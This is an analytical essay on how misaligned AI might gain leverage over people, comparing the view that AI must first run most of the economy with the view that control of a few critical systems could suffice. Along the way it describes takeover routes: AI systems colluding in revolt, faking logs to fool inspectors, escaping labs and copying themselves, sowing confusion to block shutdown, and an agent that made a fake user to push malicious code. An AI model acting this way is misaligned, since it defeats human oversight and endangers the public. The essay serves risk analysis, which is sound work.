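# Control of critical systems or share of economic output: two accounts of how AI could gain leverage over people

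## What the disagreement is about

Researchers who think artificial intelligence systems may one day have enough power to overrule people disagree about what the systems would have to control first. The output-first view is that AI would have this power only after it runs most of the economy. The chokepoint view is that control of a few critical systems, such as communications, payments, computer networks or weapons, could be enough, even while AI produces a small part of the world's goods and services. Much of the argument depends on terms that people use loosely, especially "share of the economy".

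### Misaligned AI, takeover and leverage

Both views are about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. His usual example of misalignment is a system whose long-run goal is a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. This definition concerns a system's aims rather than its skill, so a clumsy system that is trying to help counts as aligned. A misaligned system may still do excellent work as long as that serves its own goal.

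In a takeover, AI systems rather than people decide what happens, and people cannot reverse it. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture, quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, that the AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. An AI that blacked out a city for a week would do great harm without taking over, because engineers could restore the power and switch the AI off.

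The disagreement is about AI acting on its own goals. People could also use obedient AI to seize power for themselves, which raises a similar question, but the ambitions and the need for allies would then be human.

Leverage is the ability to make others act against their wishes because refusing would be worse for them than complying. For example, a hospital pays a criminal $2 million to unlock its records if it expects a month without them to cost more. The threat works even if the criminal has no share of the health care industry.

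To have leverage over people, a party must be able to withhold something they depend on and make its return conditional on obedience. During Christiano's (2023) talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, an audience member asked whether humanity was already in the position he described, since a large fraction of people would die if the power grid went out. People do depend on the grid that heavily, but this dependence doesn't give the grid leverage, because it has no goals and can't make demands. The goals of AI systems therefore matter as well as their place in the economy.

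### Three meanings of AI's share of the economy

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. The International Monetary Fund expects GWP to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, world output would double in about 23 years.

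"AI's share of the economy" can mean the share of economic output that AI produces, the share of the world's assets that AI owns or controls, or the share of economic decisions that AI makes. For example, an imaginary investment fund holds $10 billion for pensioners and charges them 0.5% a year, and an AI system picks and executes every trade.

- The AI's output is at most the $50 million fee, less what the firm pays for data, computing and other inputs. Buying shares from another investor changes who owns them and adds nothing to GDP beyond the cost of the service.
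- The AI owns nothing. The pensioners own the $10 billion.
- The AI decides where all $10 billion goes.

The last figure is 200 times the first, but the comparison is loose because it sets a stock of wealth against a yearly flow of income. Even the output figure depends on a convention for dividing credit for the fee between the AI and the staff who supervise it.

An AI can also have a large output but little control. For example, it might write most of a company's software while people choose what to build and approve each change. An AI could also gain assets without producing anything, by stealing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They suggest that an AI loose on the internet could copy the method to pay for larger projects. The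 stolen money would not count as AI's contribution to GDP.

An AI can make decisions without having leverage, even though decisions seem to be the measure closest to power. In the example, the AI directs the $10 billion, but the pensioners can withdraw their money and the manager can turn the system off. The AI would gain leverage only if turning it off became worse than keeping it on, perhaps because nobody at the firm could still run the portfolio by hand.

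### Chokepoints, denial and command

A chokepoint is a system or input that many activities need, that few parties control, and that nobody can replace quickly. Bread is not a chokepoint because many bakers make it, and a famous painting with a single owner is not one because factories can run without it. The large transformers in a power grid come much closer, since whole regions rely on them and, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, replacing one can take years.

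Control of a chokepoint can mean the power to stop a system from working (denial) or the power to make it do what one wants (command). An attacker who burns out a region's transformers denies everyone electricity but can no longer use the grid either. An attacker who runs the control room can cut off one district, supply another, and offer to reverse both decisions later. Command therefore gives a far better bargaining position, though it is usually much harder to achieve.

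Control of one system does not automatically give control of another. Jake Steckler once commanded a military company with roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) writes that AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Most such equipment has human operators and no internet connection. If he is right, an AI could use those systems to coerce civilians and still be unable to stop or direct the army.

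Leverage can also be temporary. A threat to withhold something works only until the victims restore it, find a substitute or learn to live without it. Control lasts only if they never manage any of these, or if the AI uses the first concessions it wins to strengthen its position before they do. AI also depends on people to supply its chips and electricity until it could keep running and multiplying even if every human died, which is the kind of self-sufficiency Cotra and Lee debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

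### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters for anyone trying to prevent a takeover is the point of no return, the day when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before AI holds political control.

Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. In the second, many narrow AI systems are already in use throughout the economy, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so tribal that companies and governments can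 no longer take the risk seriously. He adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the process may already have started.

The persuasion case is a useful test of the vocabulary because people pass the point of no return without any AI threatening anyone, and so without any AI holding leverage in the strict sense. An AI can also hold leverage without people passing that point. It might extort a government for a month, then lose its leverage and leave people more alert than before.

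The concept is hard to apply because nobody can directly observe the date, which depends on what people could still have achieved if they had tried. Statisticians, by contrast, measure economic growth every quarter, though it may be the wrong thing to measure.

### Slow takeoff, measured by growth

"Takeoff" is AI's transition from having a small influence in the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano instead proposed a test based on growth, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

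Even a "slow" takeoff, with output doubling steadily every four years, means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* worked through the simplest case, in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100.

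| Year | AI output | AI's share of the total | Growth of the total in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 75% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and fully doubles if human output grows by even 1% a year. The one-year doubling follows immediately. This world passes the test for a slow takeoff, yet AI's share rises from about 1% to half of output in four years, and growth stays in single digits for the first two. Perfect substitution is a strong assumption, and real economies would probably adjust less smoothly.

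In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects to using growth as a metric at all. He argues that accelerating growth and the point of no return are separate effects of advancing AI, and that either could arrive years before the other.

### The two views at their strongest

On the output-first view, a misaligned AI that rebels while AI runs little of the economy gets caught. Today people still do most of the work, watch most of the systems and can repair or switch off what goes wrong, and other AI systems would help them. The danger comes when AI runs the factories, data centers and investment firms and also does the policing and monitors other AI. If these systems then failed together, people could no longer correct the failure and might not even understand it. Christiano described such a world in 2023 as the setting for the single most likely catastrophe.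 AI could reach this position without seizing anything, because firms and governments would hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason.

On the chokepoint view, an AI could threaten thousands of industries without replacing them, because those industries depend on a few networks that contribute only modestly to GDP. It would need the skills to get into the right systems and stay there. These skills may come earlier than those needed to automate construction, nursing and farming, and they may take effect within days, whereas building robots and factories takes years. AI could therefore go from negligible to decisive leverage without any unusual change in national statistics. Kokotajlo's own case goes beyond infrastructure to include political influence and persuading officials to ignore warnings, but it leads to the same conclusion about economic output.

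### Sufficient, necessary, or merely first

Three separate claims tend to travel together in this debate.

Output alone is not enough to support the claim that AI can prevail over people if it produces most of what they need. Enslaved people produced most of the wealth of some plantation colonies but had almost no power there, because the owners held the weapons and could punish anyone who stopped working. Christiano makes a more careful claim, that if all AI systems wanted to disempower humanity, including those in charge of monitoring and law enforcement, he thinks they would probably succeed. He therefore assumes that the systems act together, and he counts control of decisions and force along with production. He also expects AI to reach this position in the futures he hopes for, where the systems could take over but do not want to.

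**A large share of output is necessary for power.** On this account, no AI could prevail over people without such a share. This is the claim that proponents of the chokepoint view deny, and it is false if an AI has even one workable route to power from a small base. Someone can reject it and still accept that a large share would be sufficient.

**A large share of output will come first.** This forecast about timing could turn out true even if AI doesn't need a large share of output to gain leverage. For instance, companies might deploy AI everywhere before any system can capture and hold a chokepoint.

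Sorted this way, the best-known representatives of the two views are closer together than the labels suggest. Christiano described broad deployment as the likeliest path but not the only one, which is a claim about order rather than necessity. He has since moved further from necessity. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of a takeover within that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. It is hard to see how AI could produce most of the world's output that soon, so most of that risk presumably comes from some other path. Kokotajlo grants that the point of no return may come just as growth takes off, or years later, and argues only that no one should count on this.

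## The view that AI must run most of the economy first

The argument for the output-first view is mainly about how AI will spread. It has four steps.

1. Firms, governments and private users put AI to work wherever it saves money or gives them an edge, so AI spreads as it improves.
2. To overpower people, AI systems would need to be good at many kinds of work. They would also need to be in place where that work happens, such as in factories, data centers and armed forces.
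3. Until AI is in place that widely, people can notice a hostile system, cope without it or switch it off.
4. AI therefore gains decisive power once it has spread through the economy, or later.

Most people in the debate accept that AI will spread, but they disagree about whether humans could deal with a hostile AI at every stage before then.

### A world in which AI does most of the work

In the scenario from Christiano's 2023 talk, before anything goes wrong, AI systems already design and run warehouses, factories and data centers, design and operate robots, write most computer code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most financial trades and run most investment firms. If a war broke out, they would fight it. People still work in these fields but rely on AI to tell them what is going on and advise them on strategy. Christiano did not say how far away such a world is, but he said that if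 AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would not take long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions. That thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or about ten years.

In Christiano's scenario, people understand the world less and less. The AI systems have learned from far more data about their fields than any person could, and they think faster. Today, someone who installs an AI system usually has to learn a good deal about the job it will do, but AI would take over that work too. Christiano doesn't think this ignorance is a disaster in itself. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does, though in his scenario that somebody is usually an AI.

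If people can't follow the reasoning behind an AI system's decisions, they have to train it by judging the results, and the system can learn to make bad results look good, for example by altering the logs that a human inspector will read later. Human inspectors also can't do most of the checking, because decisions come too fast and, in a conflict, one side often makes the situation confusing on purpose. AI systems therefore catch and correct most of the bad behavior of other AI systems, and people have to trust the monitors as well as the systems they monitor.

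Christiano worries about correlated failure, in which many AI systems go wrong together because similar training gave them similar flaws. One untrustworthy system would not be enough to cause a catastrophe, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. He compares the situation to a revolt or a coup. If a takeover needs at least 70 out of 100 AI systems to succeed, a system that expects 10 others to join will stay loyal, since the rest would crush it. A system that expects 90 others to join doesn't have that reason to stay loyal. Loyalty and revolt are each stable once everyone expects them. A war could tip the systems from loyalty to revolt by making it harder for people to notice and fix problems. A few systems behaving strangely could also tip them, if this persuades other systems that people are losing control. As AI takes over more of the world's work, the number needed might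 fall from 70 to 15, and then a small group of rebels could set off the rest.

AI had a small role in the economy when Christiano gave the talk, so he thought people would probably be fine even if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them at once. He added that this was "not totally obvious".

He also argued that years without small AI revolts should not reassure people. When an AI system misbehaves in a small way, its developers train it not to do that again. The system may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehavior that people can catch and correct. Developers who see no small revolts can't easily tell which it learned.

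In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano explained why people couldn't take the work back. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability. People would have nobody else of comparable ability to give the work to, and they might not be sure that anything was wrong. By the time they were sure, the AI systems could stop them, partly because AI would, he expected, run most of the militaries that matter unless people were very careful. He thought the world was more likely to "gradually drift off the rails" than to end up in a war. People would be like a very rich man who gives orders to his staff, finds that nothing comes of them, and can't work out who to hold responsible.

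Christiano did not claim that a takeover has to happen this way. During the 2023 talk, he agreed with an audience member's objection that people would understand AI systems better if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each. He then said that almost every step of his talk could be removed and some risk would remain, because each step only makes the situation somewhat worse. He also accepted that a single AI scheming against a world still run by people could be a source of risk.

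### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome without any rebellion. It argues that governments and markets serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second, which is easier to overlook, is that governments and markets can't work without people.

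In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what ordinary people want because those people have money, mostly earned by doing work that firms need. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly for the view that this need pushed governments to be more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs most people to go along with the regime most of the time.

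AI could remove the need for human workers. A firm that lets AI act at once will tend to beat one that waits for human approval. AI is also cheap to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. Once young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes the switch to AI more likely. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to care what citizens think. People might try to use the law to protect their position, but the companies that profit from AI would have more and more money to spend on changing it.

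Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get basic necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither outcome requires any AI system to want power or to plan together with other AI systems.

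People now have leverage over firms and governments because they can refuse to work, pay or fight. The process the paper describes takes that leverage away, and either AI systems or the few people who own them could gain from it. People's leverage weakens a little with every job that AI takes over, with no threshold at half of output or any other share.

Nobody has seen an economy that could do without human labor, so the evidence is indirect. Countries that depend on oil and gas revenue are a partial comparison. Qatar's government gets most of its revenue from gas and oil and does not tax its citizens' wages. Its citizens are rich but have little say over national policy, which looks much like relative disempowerment. Norway, however, had free elections long before it found oil, and it has kept them. Institutions may outlast some of the needs that helped create them, though Norway still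 needs its citizens to run its hospitals and defend its borders.

The mechanism is a good reason to fear a world in which AI does most of the work. But it has no bearing on what a hostile AI could do by hacking or making threats, so it is no reason to feel safe if AI does little of the work.

### Handing over critical systems

Duncan Sabien argues in *Takeover Not Required*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that AI will not need to seize important systems because people will gladly hand them over. MIRI wants AI developers to stop before they build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in every intellectual ability. The essay gives Sabien's own opinion, which MIRI as a whole may not share.

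Sabien begins with the financial incentives to use AI. In 2016 Google used an AI system from DeepMind to reduce by 40% the energy needed to cool its servers. A saving like that soon becomes standard, and a company that gave it up would fall behind. He then imagines two investment firms with equally good AI. The first has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the second acts immediately. If the AI really is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more, so the first firm loses the market by keeping control of its AI.

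He also argues that a system able to threaten all of humanity would have to be among the most powerful in the world, and that people connect the most powerful systems to everything they can. So the dangerous system will probably be running many parts of the economy and infrastructure before anyone knows it is dangerous.

Sabien thinks people could physically take the systems back but probably won't, even leaving aside what they would lose by doing without AI. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes in his honor. Critics objected that this would waste millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. An AI shutdown would have to last much longer and involve rival countries, and many people would not believe the threat was real.

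The Edison story is a weak guide to an emergency, because nobody thought the country needed a blackout. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed schools, borders and much of business within weeks, at enormous cost, to slow a virus that some of their citizens considered harmless. But they acted after people had started dying, and their timing and strictness varied. A patchy response might be little better than none against an AI that could copy itself from one country to another.

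Both sides can use Sabien's argument, because it makes a handover likely without settling whether AI would first run critical systems or most of the economy. It supports the output-first view by explaining how AI could come to run most of the economy without a fight. But the systems he names are the power grid, the financial system and the internet, which are among the best candidates for chokepoints. Suppose a grid operator with $10 billion in yearly costs lets an AI run its control rooms because this saves 2%. The AI then adds about $200 million a year to the economy, while every business in the region depends on its decisions. If operators do this early, AI could control critical systems while its share of output is still tiny. If regulators and cautious engineers keep AI out of the control rooms until it is common everywhere else, the output-first view is right about the order.

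### Christiano's warnings in late 2026

Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could come much sooner than he used to. In an earlier interview with Patel, he forecast a 15% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Wells quotes him as saying that the three-year risk is "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he stressed in a November 2026 interview with Patel that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

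The reasons in Field's report concern the goals AI systems are learning. Training rewards them for high scores, which is not the same as helping people. As an example, Christiano described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When a human maintainer got in its way, it set up a fake user to argue that the code was fine. Field's report does not mention a route to takeover or AI's share of the economy, so the three-year warning, as she reports it, is not evidence that the 2023 scenario has been confirmed or withdrawn.

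According to Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Christiano told Patel how a group of rogue AI agents could gain control of the company that built it and copy itself to outside computers. Billions of copies would then take over internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Nothing in Häggström's summary requires AI to run warehouses or investment firms first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, which could make AI improve very quickly.

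That is much closer to the chokepoint view than the 2023 talk was, but Christiano may not have changed his mind about how takeovers work. He had always allowed for other routes, and Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016. Christiano also told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lies beyond the next year, so AI could still spread widely first. The simplest reading is that he still sees several routes and that AI progress has brought one of the quicker ones closer.

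Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, describes one intermediate position. She also imagines rogue agents taking control of an AI company, but in her version governments and militaries may by then depend fully on the company's systems. AI's leverage would still require people to depend on it, but only in the state and its armed forces rather than across the whole economy.

### How well the premises hold up

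Kulveit et al. and Sabien make a strong case that AI will spread wherever it is profitable, but it is more profitable in some places than in others. An AI company's best use of a new model may be to help build the next one, before any customer has access. AI research makes up a very small part of world output. If that research speeds up enough, the most capable AI in the world could for a time be one that almost nobody outside the company has used. Then Sabien would be wrong to expect the most dangerous system to be running much of the economy already, as would anyone who expects broad deployment to come before dangerous ability.

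The claim that AI needs to be both capable and present in many fields combines two separate requirements. A system could learn engineering, law and military planning without ever running a factory or an army. In the interview with Patel, Christiano explained why even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it.

Physical presence is harder to do without, since someone has to drive the trucks and fly the helicopters, but that someone could be a person. Dictators rely on other people to grow their food and repair their power lines, for pay or out of fear. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes another of the Toronto lectures, in which Christiano said that an AI could recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. At a minimum, then, an AI needs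 people who will work for it, willingly or not, but it is much less clear that it needs to replace them.

The most important premise of this view is that people can deal with a hostile AI until AI is everywhere. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI began to break loose in May 2026, quickly reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and in August the public learned that the situation had been much worse than the company first implied. The episode is some evidence against the idea that the world would find out promptly. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people could cope, because OpenAI's staff may have known earlier than the public did and the agents came nowhere near a takeover.

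Switching off a hostile AI could also fail for political reasons. In the lecture that Gibbs describes, Christiano said that if a government took drastic action against an AI, the AI could spread confusion about what was happening. People might not know whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing AI. Officials who wanted to shut down data centers would then face opposition from part of the public.

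The blog Astral Codex Ten sets out a version of the premise in which people's advantage over AI is temporary. People start out with much more power than AI, and for a while they could do so much damage in a fight that attacking them would not be worth it. Their advantage ends when AI systems are smarter and faster than people and control the economy, perhaps along with the armed forces. Until then, people would get several warnings and could recover from their first mistakes. This account assumes that AI improves continuously, so that no single model gets far ahead of the rest.

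The output-first view also assumes that people will put AI to use fast enough to keep up with its improving abilities, which now looks like its shakiest assumption. On AXRP in 2021, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles what people can get done and AI that makes human workers obsolete. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, might say one month. In Toronto in 2026, Gibbs reports, Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. The milestones differ slightly, and the second timeline is a scenario rather than a forecast, so comparing them does not show exactly how much his view has changed. In five years, companies could build many robots and reorganize many factories. In a few months they could do very little of that, and AI would become superhuman while people still did most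 of the world's work.

### Half of world output as an upper bound

In a more modest argument, a commenter in an online discussion with Kokotajlo suggested that an AI that controlled resources worth more than half of world GDP could probably take over by military force alone. It would not need superhuman persuasion or some unknown weakness in human institutions. If so, a takeover would require at most half of world output.

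An upper bound is useful, but it can't show that a large share is necessary. If AI could take over with 50% of output, the smallest sufficient share is at most 50%, but it could still be 40%, 5% or 0.1%. Showing that AI must run most of the economy first would require an argument for a lower bound, a share below which AI would always lose. The commenter wanted such an argument too, but had only a rough idea of where to look for it. Christiano's talk doesn't contain one either, and his remark that most of the talk's steps could be removed counts against a high lower bound.

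In 1945 the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not gain control of the Soviet Union or China. It never made an all-out attempt, and it had to worry about voters and casualties in a way that an AI might not. Still, the case suggests that even half of the world's output does not guarantee victory over opponents who are prepared to fight.

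The word "control" matters as well. AI systems that produce half of the world's goods on their owners' orders can't turn those goods into weapons unless they can also ignore the orders. They would also have to act together, since rival systems with a tenth of world output each would use much of their strength against one another. With these conditions, the bound roughly describes the world in Christiano's talk.

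The true figure is below one half, and how far below depends on what an AI could achieve through skill rather than resources. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo's answer was to look directly at skills instead of economic output.

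## The view that a few critical systems could be enough

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, made the first full case that AI could gain decisive power before it raises growth in world output from about 3% a year to perhaps 9% or more. He thinks this order is likely but not certain.

Most of his scenarios involve governments, armies and public opinion rather than power grids or payment networks. They still fit the chokepoint view, because millions of people depend on their government and can't quickly replace it. An AI that steers a government's decisions controls a great deal that it does not produce.

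### Two effects, each with its own delay

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that better AI would cause faster growth. He thinks other possible causes, such as fusion power and space mining, are unlikely to speed up growth within twenty years. Better AI would also cause the point of no return, but the two effects may depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow.

Suppose AI becomes able to do most factory and office work in 2030, but firms need six years to put it to use, so economic growth speeds up in 2036. Suppose also that AI becomes able to manipulate a major government in 2033 and needs one year to do it. People then pass the point of no return in 2034, two years before growth speeds up, even though the dangerous ability arrived three years after the useful one. If firms needed only two years, growth would speed up in 2032, before the point of no return.

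Anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. Kokotajlo says that "variance and uncertainty" are on his side. They support his claim that the dates could be years apart, but they give no reason to expect power before growth rather than after it. For that, he relies on more specific arguments.

### Why power might come first

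The skills needed to succeed in politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to transform a whole economy. Kokotajlo offers little direct evidence for this, but notes that AI has often mastered supposedly hard skills before supposedly easy ones.

His argument from cost is more concrete. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might need only one brilliant AI adviser and could pay $1 million a day for it. That is $365 million a year, about 0.0003% of world output. In another scenario, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought. No company would use it for accounting at that price, but a government might consider it good value. This difference would be temporary, since prices fall as chips and software improve. The owners of such an expensive adviser might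 also watch it closely.

Changing an economy also takes time. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms. In a variant that Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested and Kokotajlo added to his essay, regulation keeps AI out of much of the economy until the AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett cited a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly reorganization and may at first have reduced output.

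Christiano was not convinced by the argument about delay. In Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, Christiano said that companies would develop AI products much faster than past products, so they could deploy each version and speed up the economy before a much better version existed. This directly answers the argument, at least for software, but it is less convincing for factories, which still need concrete and machine tools.

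Kokotajlo's last argument is that an AI could succeed without sending robots into the streets. If it could neutralize its opponents, its position would improve with time. In 2020 he described those opponents as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. If the method used to make an AI safe had failed, the AI would only need to persuade officials that it had worked, and it could do so by supporting the many respected people already saying this.

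Christiano's public warnings in 2026 show that the description of the opposition is out of date. An AI would now have more people to discredit, but it would still not need to win every argument, because officials who are unsure whether a system is dangerous may keep using it while experts disagree.

Some of Kokotajlo's other scenarios don't require a scheming AI. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research secret, so that economic growth stays normal while a few governments gain enormous abilities. A company that dismisses the risks of AI might use its own obedient AI to win the public debate about those risks. Kokotajlo says that dozens of actors can already cause a global catastrophe, while none can noticeably speed up world growth. This shows that destruction can be easier than production, but an AI that needs people to maintain its hardware would gain little from destroying them.

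### Why AI might be useful first

Kokotajlo argues that AI would have to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, for illustration 30%, to speed up growth. By the time AI can do that much, he says, it "doesn't seem crazy" that it can also do enough to bring about at least one point of no return. He is responding to the objection that AI will probably raise growth before it threatens anyone, since there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power.

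AI that does nearly a third of human tasks is a major part of the economy, even if growth statistics don't yet show it, so the reply offers little support for expecting a takeover while AI is barely in use. It also shows only that AI could gain power by the time it does that many tasks.

The likelihood of such a takeover depends on how many skills it requires. Suppose there are 20 separate routes to power, each requiring five skills, and AI acquires skills in random order. Once it has 30% of all skills, the chance that it has all five for a given route is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%. The chance that it has all the skills for at least one of the 20 routes is about 5%. If each route requires only two skills, that chance is about 85%. In practice, AI does not acquire skills at random, and some useful skills are also dangerous. For example, companies pay well for AI that can write software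 and find flaws in it, and the same abilities help an attacker break into computer networks.

Whether automating 30% of tasks would produce unusual growth also depends on how fast it happens. If workers moved from the automated tasks to the remaining 70%, output could rise by about 43%. Spread over ten years, this would add less than 4 percentage points a year to growth, so total growth would probably stay below Kokotajlo's 9%. Over three years, it would add nearly 13 points a year.

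In an online question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano gave rough odds on several of Kokotajlo's scenarios. He gave about 25% to a fast takeoff, as measured by growth, 10% to AI that enables a small group to take over the world before it noticeably speeds up growth, and 5% to countries or companies hoarding the technology. He thought a hoarder would need a very large lead to stay ahead of a rival that used AI throughout its economy. He said he had made the numbers up on the spot, and his much more urgent warnings in 2026 suggest that he would give different ones now.

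He also thought the point of no return was hard to date because it depends on how hard people try to avoid it. If they make no unusual effort, the outcome may be settled long before advanced AI exists. If they show unprecedented political will, he thought, output would most likely be growing by more than 100% a year before it was too late. Some of the disagreement about dates is therefore about how people would respond to a warning.

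### European power before industrial growth

Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, he says, European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks it was fairly clear by then that Europeans would come to dominate the world, and that other peoples could do little to prevent it. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850.

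Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. He used population estimates, which are easier to find for this period than output estimates.

| Period | Yearly population growth, Britain | Yearly population growth, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

These rates are tiny by today's standards, but the world rate doubled after 1500 and more than doubled again after 1700. Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output in which an observer might have noticed a lasting change no earlier than 1700. He still thought Europe's dominance was settled by then, but conceded that the history supported him less than he had believed.

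Historians would also dispute how much Europeans dominated in 1700. According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds. Even in 1800 China was a major power that no European state could command. Europeans were strong at sea in 1700, but knowing what happened in the nineteenth century makes it easier to see this as the start of world domination.

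### Cortés and his allies

The individual conquests are a better test of whether a small force can win. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had about 5 million people, according to the University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519*, or about 10,000 people for every Spaniard. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and ruled through him for several months. The Aztecs then drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. In 1521 Cortés returned with a much larger army and took the city.

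Almost none of that army was Spanish. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought in the final assault alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, the historian Matthew Restall puts the Spanish share of the attackers below 1%. Most of the others were Nahuas, as were the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire.

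The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had been at war with the Aztecs for nearly sixty years and was slowly losing. According to HistoryNet, the Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés and nearly destroyed him. After several days of battle, 50 of the 300 Spaniards who had marched inland with him were dead and most of the rest were wounded. His porters could have carried only enough ammunition for about 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. Tlaxcala's rulers then called off the attack because they had seen that Spanish guns and crossbows could break up a line of infantry, which their own weapons could not do. Tlaxcalan soldiers could use the surviving Spaniards as shock troops, then pour through the gaps and attack the Aztecs from the side.

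So the small force supplied something scarce that made a large army much more effective, rather than defeating an empire alone. The Tlaxcalans had at least as much leverage in 1519, since they could have let Cortés starve. But the Spaniards eventually ruled Mexico, breaking treaties with their allies along the way. Restall notes that the wars of conquest went on for another 26 years.

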